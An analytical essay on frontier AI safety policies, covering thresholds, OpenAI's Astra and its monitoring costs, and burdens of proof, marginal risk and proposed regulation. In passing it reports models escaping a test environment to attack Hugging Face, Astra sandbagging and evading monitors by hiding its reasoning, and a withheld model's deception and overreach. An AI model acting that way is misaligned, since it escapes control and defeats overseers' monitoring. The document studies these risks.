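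A little pressure can go a long way when a result is close. In the trial of experts' biology plans that Anterola and colleagues discuss, help from Claude Opus 4.5 multiplied scores by 1.97, and the limit was 2. Suppose the true figure for some model is exactly 2, so that each trial has an even chance of coming out below. If testers accept any result below the limit but rerun the trial once when the result is above it, they will end up with a passing result

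1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%

of the time. Nobody has to falsify anything, and the testers may sincerely believe that the first trial was flawed. There is no sign that Anthropic did this. The point is that nobody outside could tell if it had.

Version 3.0 reduces the pressure by requiring less of the company when a model crosses a threshold. For the higher biology threshold, Anthropic planned to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers about them. None of these steps requires a pause. When the company judged in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 was below this threshold, it had much less reason to slant its judgment than under the old policy. The judgment also made much less difference to what the company had to do.

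The alternative was to keep the demanding response but let somebody else make the judgment. Anthropic has moved slightly toward this. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and it approves the reviewers. Otherwise, as GovAI complains, the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

### Thresholds that moved

Version 3.0 was the largest of a series of changes companies made to their thresholds as models improved. OpenAI made a big one in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it stopped treating persuasion as a risk under its framework and relied on its terms of service and monitoring instead. It had previously said it wouldn't release a model above "medium" risk. Now it would consider releasing a model rated "high" with suitable safeguards, and even one rated "critical" if a rival had already released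 something similar.

| Date | Change | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic turned its threshold for models that copy themselves into a checkpoint for more testing | The ability did not justify the safeguards |
| March 2025 | Anthropic split its AI research threshold in two and added one for help to state weapons programs | To clarify which abilities need more than its next set of safeguards |
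| April 2025 | OpenAI dropped persuasion and allowed the release of High models with safeguards | A sharper focus on the risks that matter most |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves its security had to stop | It called this a minor revision |
| February 2026 | Anthropic removed the entry-level researcher threshold and kept only the higher one | Part of the general rewrite |
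| February 2026 | Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons and added sabotage by AI | None for the removal |
| April 2026 | Anthropic specified that AI must double the pace of progress, not the productivity of researchers | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| May 2026 | Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons | To follow the threat more closely |

OpenAI gave its reason in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), where it also promised stronger requirements for what counts as reducing a risk enough. Replacing a ban on releasing dangerous models with stronger requirements is reasonable in principle, because a ban gives a company little reason to develop good safeguards for those models.

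The April 2026 clarification probably matters, because Anthropic chose the reading of the threshold that a model will reach later. That reading requires the pace of progress to double, rather than the amount researchers get done. If progress depends equally on researchers and computing power, doubling what researchers get done multiplies the pace by √2, or about 1.4, so they would have to become four times as productive to double the pace. Anthropic says the new wording doesn't significantly change the policy, and it may always have meant this.

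The threshold for novel weapons became easier to cross in one way and harder in another. In February, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" a team build a weapon far worse than Covid-19. By July, the weapon needed only to be as bad as Covid-19, but the model had to replace a rare specialist from start to finish. A model that helps a lot without replacing a specialist might have crossed the February threshold but not the July one.

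Anthropic added the insider exclusion in the same month that it activated its safeguards for Opus 4. Karnofsky says some staff had thought the security standard was meant to stop even skilled employees with authorized access to the weights, which was never realistic in the time available. Anthropic met the standard after the edit made it achievable.

GovAI judges the February changes fairly mildly. It notes that Anthropic did not lower its current protections and weakened only what it would do later. It guesses that Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons because the company had come to think AI was unlikely to cause a catastrophe with them. Dropping the researcher threshold had a more immediate effect, because Anthropic had just admitted that it was struggling to rule that threshold out, and the next one up was much further away.

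The timing looks worse than it is, because Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite for about a year, and mistakes in a threshold tend to come to light when a model gets close to it and people start reading the wording carefully. The direction of the changes is still concerning, because when models were near a threshold, companies mostly relaxed it or moved it further off. The new thresholds they added covered dangers that were still distant, except for one on sabotage, where Anthropic's planned response was to describe the situation in its Risk Reports.

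### Astra

The hardest test of a threshold came in August 2026. A month earlier, some of OpenAI's models had broken out of the isolated environment where the company was testing them and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Astra, another OpenAI model, was not involved. While OpenAI was repairing its research systems, early tests showed that Astra was far better at hacking than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On August 7 the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

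OpenAI applied its rules for developing Critical models to Astra before confirming that the model had reached that level. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It had been monitoring training and tests that involved tools, such as those for running code, and it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

Confirmation took another 25 days. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but it could have seen some of those flaws during training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better than Sol on these too, and it also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. With experts directing the assessment, it built an attack that took over a computer when a browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a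 well-defended operating system. If OpenAI had waited for this evidence, it would have spent those weeks developing a Critical model under the rules for a High one.

OpenAI also slowed its training. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and earns rewards for doing them well. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on August 28. In mid-August, a significant number of other jobs were still on hold until safer environments were ready.

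The threshold may explain only part of this response. OpenAI cites both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down, but it later attributed the two-week pause to the incident. It had just lost control of its models and would presumably have stopped to fix the problem even without a safety policy. The threshold mainly determined which work on Astra could continue and how closely the company monitored that work.

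OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first announcement. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the incident and the extra safety work had delayed the release by "a certain number of weeks". OpenAI first gave access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group that included the US government. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests the delay may be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model because of cyber concerns.

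Anthropic saw no need to follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behavior that might call for a pause. That may be true, but Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, so outsiders had no written rule to hold the company to.

### What the safeguards cost and bought

The Astra case includes the only published figure for the running cost of a major safeguard. OpenAI checks its models' activity in stages. Simple detectors scan all the text a model produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. The company aims to issue an alert within half an hour. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity.

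*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all this adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for inference, which means running a model rather than training it. The figure applies only to the inference covered, not to everything the company runs. OpenAI also says the overhead varies a lot from one job to another.

The strong safeguards in the example cost $50 million, which at this rate would pay for monitoring $250 million worth of inference. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on monitored inference would pay $200 million. If monitoring removed half the risk of a $100 billion catastrophe, it would break even at a probability of

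$200 million ÷ ($100 billion × 0.5) = 0.4%

or 1 in 250. The middle group of experts, at 1 in 1,000, would reject it. So monitoring is cheap compared with withholding a model but not cheap in absolute terms, and the cost grows with use. OpenAI now pays it for customers' use of Astra with tools as well, at what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost".

OpenAI describes other drawbacks without giving figures. It says that securing its research systems "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It also warned customers that the checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems, and might also stop long-running tasks unrelated to security.

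The money bought better refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol, so the share getting past the model's own refusals fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. Someone who can try ten independent jailbreaks against Astra would still have about a 59% chance that at least one works, which is why OpenAI puts filters and account monitoring around the model. In tests modeled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

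However, OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it, which weakens the monitoring. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI says it has seen this mostly when the model was told to do it, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol overall. But the company is spending a fifth extra on a monitor that its models are getting better at evading, and a low score on the next capability test will be slightly weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability.

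OpenAI has since moved toward requirements that don't depend on crossing a threshold. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, told reporters that the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. By late September, OpenAI wanted structured safety documentation before it continued any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, arranges the company's safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release. This fits the earlier argument for adopting low-effort measures before any alarm.

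### The model OpenAI didn't release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

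The company withheld the model because of how it behaved, not because of a capability threshold. It already had a Critical model on sale, so even another Critical result would not by itself have kept this one back. Testers could observe the behavior directly, so they didn't need to estimate how many criminals might misuse the model or how far they would get.

Withholding an upgrade is also much cheaper than withholding a company's only strong model, because customers can go on using the old one. Suppose that the upgrade in the example would be worth $80 million more than its predecessor and that the developer has already paid for the safeguards, which remove 90% of the risk. The developer should withhold it if, before safeguards, it would add more than

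$80 million ÷ ($100 billion × 0.1) = 0.8%

to the yearly probability of catastrophe. For the original model that figure was 7.5%. OpenAI may also have been protecting its business, since customers don't want an assistant that deceives them. A model that helps a few strangers attack a hospital can be perfectly pleasant for everyone else to use, and the company would have less commercial reason to hold that one back.

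### Cheap responses and costly ones

Capability thresholds led to filters, access controls, better security, monitoring and some weeks of delay, often before anyone had proved that a model was dangerous. But no threshold led a company to abandon a release or to stop development for long. The two-week pause followed an accident, and the canceled release followed tests of the model's behavior. Anthropic removed its promise to pause before any model had triggered it.

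One explanation is that the companies responded proportionately. Weak evidence is enough to justify a filter but not withholding a model, and perhaps the companies have not had stronger evidence.

The other explanation is that companies bear only part of the harm they might cause. Suppose the developer in the example would bear only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. For the developer, safeguards pay off at

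$50 million ÷ ($10 billion × 0.9) ≈ 1 in 180

and withholding is better than safeguards only above

$750 million ÷ ($10 billion × 0.1) = 75%

Both figures are ten times the break-even probabilities for society as a whole. A developer like this still installs the safeguards on fairly weak evidence, but it withholds the model only if a catastrophe is more likely than not. Almost everyone would have wanted it to stop at a much lower probability. As long as the risk stays moderate, a self-interested developer therefore makes the same decisions as one with good judgment, and none of the cases so far clearly distinguishes the two.

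The companies' treatment of their own rules is a little more informative. A company that was only waiting for stronger evidence could keep pausing as a response and raise the standard of proof, so it would have no reason to delete that response in advance. Anthropic deleted it, although it had another reason to do so, because pausing is difficult if other companies don't. OpenAI kept its rule that a Critical model needs safeguards during development, and followed it within a day of concluding that Astra might qualify as Critical.

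OpenAI's version was easier to follow because it didn't require stopping everything. The company halted only the work that failed its security requirements and restarted jobs one at a time as they met the new standard. The disruption grew with the amount of unsafe work, which also gave its engineers a reason to fix things quickly. Anthropic's old rule had no option between continuing and a pause that might have lasted for years, and the people who would have had to invoke it very much wanted to avoid doing so.

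## Who must prove what, and whether competitors' conduct changes the answer

A company can install every inexpensive safeguard and still be unable to show that its model is safe, while nobody else can show that the model is dangerous. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone". Anthropic has been in this zone on biological weapons since May 2025, and the laboratory trial with novices didn't settle the matter. Neither side can prove its case there, so what happens to the model depends largely on who has the burden of proof.

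Karnofsky helped METR develop the first policies of this kind in 2023. He had imagined that models would cross a single threshold early enough for companies to stop before they imposed much risk, but late enough for campaigners to persuade governments to act. He now thinks this was a mistake and expects companies to spend a long time unable to make a good case either way.

The grey zone can be very wide. In the example of the $100 billion catastrophe, releasing the model with safeguards is the best choice whether the pessimists have a 1% or a 70% chance of being right. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, withholding the model is best at either probability, so evidence that looked inconclusive is more than enough reason to withhold it.

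### What a lone slowdown would achieve

Karnofsky doubts that a company should slow down much on its own in the grey zone. Some competitors are not far behind, and he expects at least some of them to treat a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He therefore doesn't see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would gladly stop if the others did. He also thinks a pause without compelling evidence would look like crying wolf. He accepts that a lone pause could someday be the best way to raise the alarm, but he doesn't want a company to promise one years ahead.

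There is little evidence to test this prediction. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August 2026, Anthropic did not follow, which is presumably what Karnofsky would have expected. A month later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favorably. But praising an essay is much easier than delaying a model, and OpenAI's slowdown may have had nothing to do with Amodei's call.

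Karnofsky wants companies to adopt safety policies that reduce risk the most relative to their burden on the business, instead of pausing alone. He says he doesn't value business goals for their own sake. He worries that a burdensome rule with modest benefits takes safety staff away from more useful work, tempts people to satisfy its wording rather than its purpose, and turns others against safety policies in general.

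In the grey zone, this principle lets the developer rank its options without knowing how dangerous the model is. In the example, the safeguards remove 90% of the risk for $50 million, and withholding the model removes the last 10% for another $750 million. A dollar spent on safeguards removes 135 times as much risk as a dollar spent on withholding, and that ratio is the same whether the risk is 1 in 10 or 1 in 100,000.

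But nobody can tell from a ranking when to stop. A developer could spend its safety budget perfectly and still release a model that almost nobody would consider safe enough. Karnofsky accepts part of this. He doesn't believe voluntary policies can make the risk very low, and he agrees that society can't leave the matter to the companies.

### Counting dangers nobody has foreseen

In April 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superintelligent AI, proposed a rule for when developers should stop. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, they argue that each developer should estimate the total risk its approach poses to society and halt when that risk exceeds the expected benefits. The estimate must include the chance that the developer fails to anticipate or detect a dangerous ability, or can't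 protect against it.

Collman and colleagues reviewed five companies' policies and found that none said how much residual risk was acceptable or explained how to estimate probabilities. The companies had mostly listed the dangers they could foresee and planned for those. Collman and colleagues compare the task to crossing a minefield, where people must also allow for mines that their detector misses. Anthropic, for example, had left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand that ability well enough. They reply that a company could justify the omission by arguing that the risk is below some stated percentage, but not by saying that it doesn't understand the risk.

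Adding unforeseen dangers can change the estimate a lot, because safeguards aimed at known dangers may do nothing about them:

residual risk = foreseen risk × share that gets past the safeguards + unforeseen risk

On the middle estimate in the example, the foreseen risk is 0.1%, and safeguards reduce it by 90%, to 0.01%. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that the developer has overlooked some path to catastrophe, and a 5% chance that such a path, if it exists, leads to catastrophe within the year. That adds 0.1%, making the total eleven times the risk from known dangers alone.

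The developer should still release the model, because withholding it is worthwhile only when the residual risk exceeds 0.75%. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of an overlooked path would put the total risk at 1.01% and withhold the model. The decision depends on the chance of an overlooked path, and neither person has much evidence for their estimate of it. Narayanan and Kapoor raise the same objection to estimates of AI catastrophe in general, and the problem is worse here because no one has described the danger.

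Collman and colleagues would answer that a guess is better than an implicit zero, and that publishing it lets others criticize it. They are right that zero is indefensible. Companies also have some evidence to base a guess on, because they sometimes discover that a safeguard has failed unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second Risk Report, says that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters for chemical and biological weapons that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. If a filter that removes 90% of a risk is off for a tenth of the time, it removes only 81%, and the remaining risk nearly doubles. Counting such failures won't reveal the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe, but it can show whether a company is too confident in its safeguards.

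Whether the stopping rule requires companies to stop depends on the estimated risk of disaster. Collman and colleagues think that disaster is the most likely result if anyone creates superintelligence with today's understanding, so they expect an honest estimate to rule out further development. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely could apply the same rule and continue. Both would at least have to publish figures that others could compare, which the companies' policies did not require.

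In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the risks of AI development depend on how people build and govern AI, and objects to treating them as a fixed number or a roll of "grim cosmic dice." That is a good argument for spending money on safeguards, but a company still has to decide whether to proceed with the methods it has now, and Collman and colleagues want it to estimate the risk of doing so.

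### What makes an argument for safety strong

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that developers whose models cross its thresholds make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. This standard puts the burden of proof on the developer but doesn't require certainty or a numerical estimate of the risk.

A developer whose AI systems might pursue goals of their own has to argue that the systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe irreversibly and substantially more likely. While that danger is only plausible, the argument can be simple and rest mostly on what the models can't do. As the danger becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to rely more on monitoring, restricted access, and evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive people. If AI systems do much of the research behind the risk assessment, the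 developer must also consider that those systems may have tampered with the evidence.

Anthropic admits that companies may disagree about what counts as a strong argument, and says that outside bodies should ideally decide which ones are good enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one attempt to meet the standard. Its case on misalignment has eight main claims. Three of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company has considered enough ways for things to go wrong. The last of these three, which Collman and colleagues found missing or unsupported in earlier policies, takes up about two of the report's 186 pages.

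Anthropic concludes that unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. It cites four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, the training these particular models received, and direct tests of their behavior. It says that each makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Whether that follows depends on how independent the evidence is. Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability of severe misalignment, and each kind of evidence divides the odds by three. Four independent kinds divide them by 81, which leaves a probability of about 1.2%. But if all four would look just as good for a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, they count as only one kind of evidence against that possibility, and the probability is still 25%. Anthropic lists models' awareness of being tested among the limitations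 of its argument.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

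That last doubt is the most damaging. Suppose that Anthropic's methods would produce a rating of "low" 95% of the time if the risk were low, and 70% of the time if it were considerably higher. A "low" rating would then reduce the odds that the risk is considerably higher by a factor of only about 1.4 (95 ÷ 70). Anthropic could be right about the risk and still have given outsiders little reason to believe it. However, it raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in the August report, so its methods can produce an unwelcome result.

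An argument that relies on a model's limited abilities also weakens as those abilities grow. METR estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, which implies growth of roughly 85% between mid-July, when the assessment was current, and METR's review on October 20. If a model had to handle tasks four times as long before it could carry out serious sabotage undetected, it would reach that point in a little over seven months. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so it would need a different argument after one or two more reports.

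### Who can check the argument

A company can write a strong-sounding argument for itself, so the standard depends heavily on the reviewers. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that the company had left out of the public report.

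METR has been more critical of Anthropic's claims about automated AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was "very low". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Under the "cannot rule out" standard, that would be enough to treat the threshold as crossed.

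Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private data for the November work. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate reason, since publishing the details might well increase the risk. The redactions also leave the public to trust METR's judgment of evidence that, by METR's own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

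Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Asking for outside review earlier would be sensible, because an outsider's opinion is most useful when people dispute whether a model has crossed a threshold.

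### When competitors are less careful

Anthropic recommends the strong-argument standard to the whole industry but doesn't promise to meet it alone, because it sees a collective-action problem in which each company's restraint does little good unless others show it too. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. It said in its policy that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

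The argument relies on marginal risk, the risk that one model adds to what already exists. Suppose the safeguards in the example let through 10% of the risk, and a competitor offers an equally capable model with no safeguards. If the developer withdraws its model and more than 10% of its would-be attackers move to the competitor's, the total risk goes up.

That calculation assumes, however, that attackers were using the guarded model even though an unguarded one was available. Attackers who knew about the competitor's model would probably have switched already. Neither withdrawing the guarded model nor removing its safeguards would then affect them. Marginal reasoning can therefore justify both keeping a model on sale and protecting it less, and both conclusions suit the company doing the reasoning.

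OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and no comparable protections, according to a clause reproduced in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

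AI Lab Watch welcomed the clause, partly because it might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. It doubted that OpenAI would stay more protective than its competitor, but thought a public promise to do so was better than nothing. It also pointed out that OpenAI's framework doesn't specify how much assurance is enough for any of its safeguards, so the starting point for any adjustment is unclear.

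### Why relative standards can raise the total risk

Williams and colleagues, at GovAI, found that at least six of thirteen companies referred explicitly or implicitly to competitors' models in their safety policies when judging marginal risk. They accept that comparing a model with a baseline is often sensible, but doubt that a competitor's latest model is a good baseline. An aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor's planes had killed more people.

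The comparison is also hard to make. A company has to work out what a competitor's model can do, though it often has trouble doing this for its own. It also has to judge safeguards that the competitor may keep secret. If it overestimates the model's abilities or underestimates the competitor's safeguards, it may weaken its own safeguards for no good reason, and competitive pressure makes both mistakes more likely.

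Even a correct comparison doesn't show that the total risk would stay the same. The risk from deliberate misuse would stay the same only if attackers know about the more dangerous model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, because models have different strengths and an attacker can combine them.

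Accidents can happen wherever people use a model, so they don't depend on attackers finding the worst one. Suppose three companies' models each carry one unit of risk, and one company then loosens its safeguards until its model carries ten. If the other two loosen their safeguards until their models carry nine units each, both are still more protective than the first company.

| Total risk from three models | Attackers all use the worst model | Accidents happen with every model |
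|---|---|---|
| All three careful | 1 | 3 |
| One company loosens its safeguards | 10 | 12 |
| The other two follow, but stay slightly safer | 10 | 28 |

For misuse of this simple kind, the other companies' safeguards no longer reduced the risk once the first company dropped its own. For accidents, following its example more than doubles the total. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent that, but only if the company can tell which column applies and estimate the total.

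Loss of control over AI is like the risks in the accident column, or worse. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, so one company's recklessness doesn't excuse another's. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might exchange code or strategies, which could make the combined danger greater than the sum of the separate dangers.

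Gradual erosion is harder to notice than one big change. If each company in turn accepts a risk 10% higher than the last company did, the accepted risk will be about 2.6 times as high after ten steps, yet each company could honestly call its own increase small. A fixed baseline prevents this, for the same reason it prevents uplift from compounding unnoticed across a company's own models.

Courts may also reject the excuse that competitors would have caused the harm anyway. Williams and colleagues compare AI companies to asbestos mines that employed the same worker one after another, where exposure at any two of them would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all of them liable. A company that had recognized a danger, installed a safeguard and later weakened it would also find it hard to claim that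 the harm was unforeseeable.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic used to have a clause like OpenAI's. Its current policy instead has commitments that get stricter when competitors are careful or far behind. The first two commitments in the table apply only to models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
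| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety | Delay as needed until its own protections match theirs |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These promises could help careful companies trust one another. If two companies each promise to match the other's protections, and each can see what the other has done, neither has to fear that caution will put it at a disadvantage. But the promises don't cover what is probably the most common case, in which a competitor is close behind and its safety is poor or unknown. Anthropic says only that it would then strongly consider a pause if its models required one.

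Under these promises, Anthropic also has no obligation to delay if it is uncertain about its competitors, whereas the "cannot rule out" standard requires a company to take precautions if it is uncertain about a model. Since companies keep their plans and safeguards secret, Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence about all of its competitors.

Anthropic limits how far it can use competitors as an excuse. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk others already create. When it cites marginal risk as part of its reason for proceeding despite high industry-wide risk, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. A company that sincerely believed it was trapped in a dangerous race would want to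 publish this information anyway.

### Rules that bind every developer

If competition is the reason for proceeding, a rule that binds everyone should remove that reason. Amodei proposes legislation on that basis, with five principles: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to pace frontier development. Under this proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company that builds a much stronger model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

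Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits. He relies on what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could well lead more companies to use evaluators and publish risk reports. It is less likely to make them accept long delays, which lose a company customers as well as money.

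The evaluators could be the most useful part of the plan, because they might supply the evidence about competitors that Anthropic's promises require if several companies gave them similar access and let them publish comparable findings. Anthropic has already begun working with some evaluators, but its redactions in November show that giving them access doesn't guarantee that anyone else sees the evidence.

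Critics suspect Amodei's motives. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to the December 2026 Axios report *AI leaders beg*. The term refers to companies shaping rules to serve themselves, for example by burdening smaller competitors. Karpf, who favors regulation, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. He also asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside the company.

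The worry has a sound economic basis. Tests and audits that cost $50 million a year would take 5% of revenue at a company that earns $1 billion, but 0.1% at one that earns $50 billion. A compulsory wait could also protect the leader, because a company that is three months ahead stays three months ahead if everyone has to wait. These effects are reasons to exempt small developers and let independent officials set the rules, but they don't show that the rules are unnecessary. A leading company would probably support some useful rules and some self-serving ones.

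Both sides can cite Anthropic's own record. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic also proposed civil penalties that rise with a company's worldwide revenue, and wanted state rules to stand unless Congress passed something at least as strict. But in October, Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked draft bill from the company was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

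Congress has alternatives to Anthropic's draft. Transformer, an AI policy publication, described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in place, which addresses one of the main complaints about Anthropic's draft.

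| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

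Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the prospects for legislation to improve when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, though the White House may resist. Even a bill that passes could take effect slowly. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. At METR's estimated pace, the length of tasks that models can complete would double five times in that period, so models might by then complete tasks 32 times as long.

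Another obstacle, Karnofsky has found, is that lawmakers are much more willing to require what companies already do, because they care a great deal about whether a safety practice is feasible without slowing the industry. That works well for filters and risk reports, but lawmakers are reluctant to impose long delays because companies say they can't undertake them alone.

An American law also can't directly control how a foreign company trains its models. Amodei wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls on chips, and the two governments have set up a hotline for reporting incidents. The hotline may help in an emergency, but it doesn't let either side verify what the other is building. The marginal-risk argument would therefore still apply between countries, even if a law stopped it from applying between American companies.

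A law would still have to assign the burden of proof for the companies it covered. If developers need approval before release, as under the MONITOR Act, inconclusive evidence could keep a model off the market. If officials have to show that a model is dangerous before blocking it, the same evidence lets the developer release it. A legislature can set different burdens for different measures, and the costs in the example suggest that it should. Developers would then have to justify leaving out safeguards, while officials would have to justify keeping a model with safeguards off the market, unless the possible loss was far larger than in the example.
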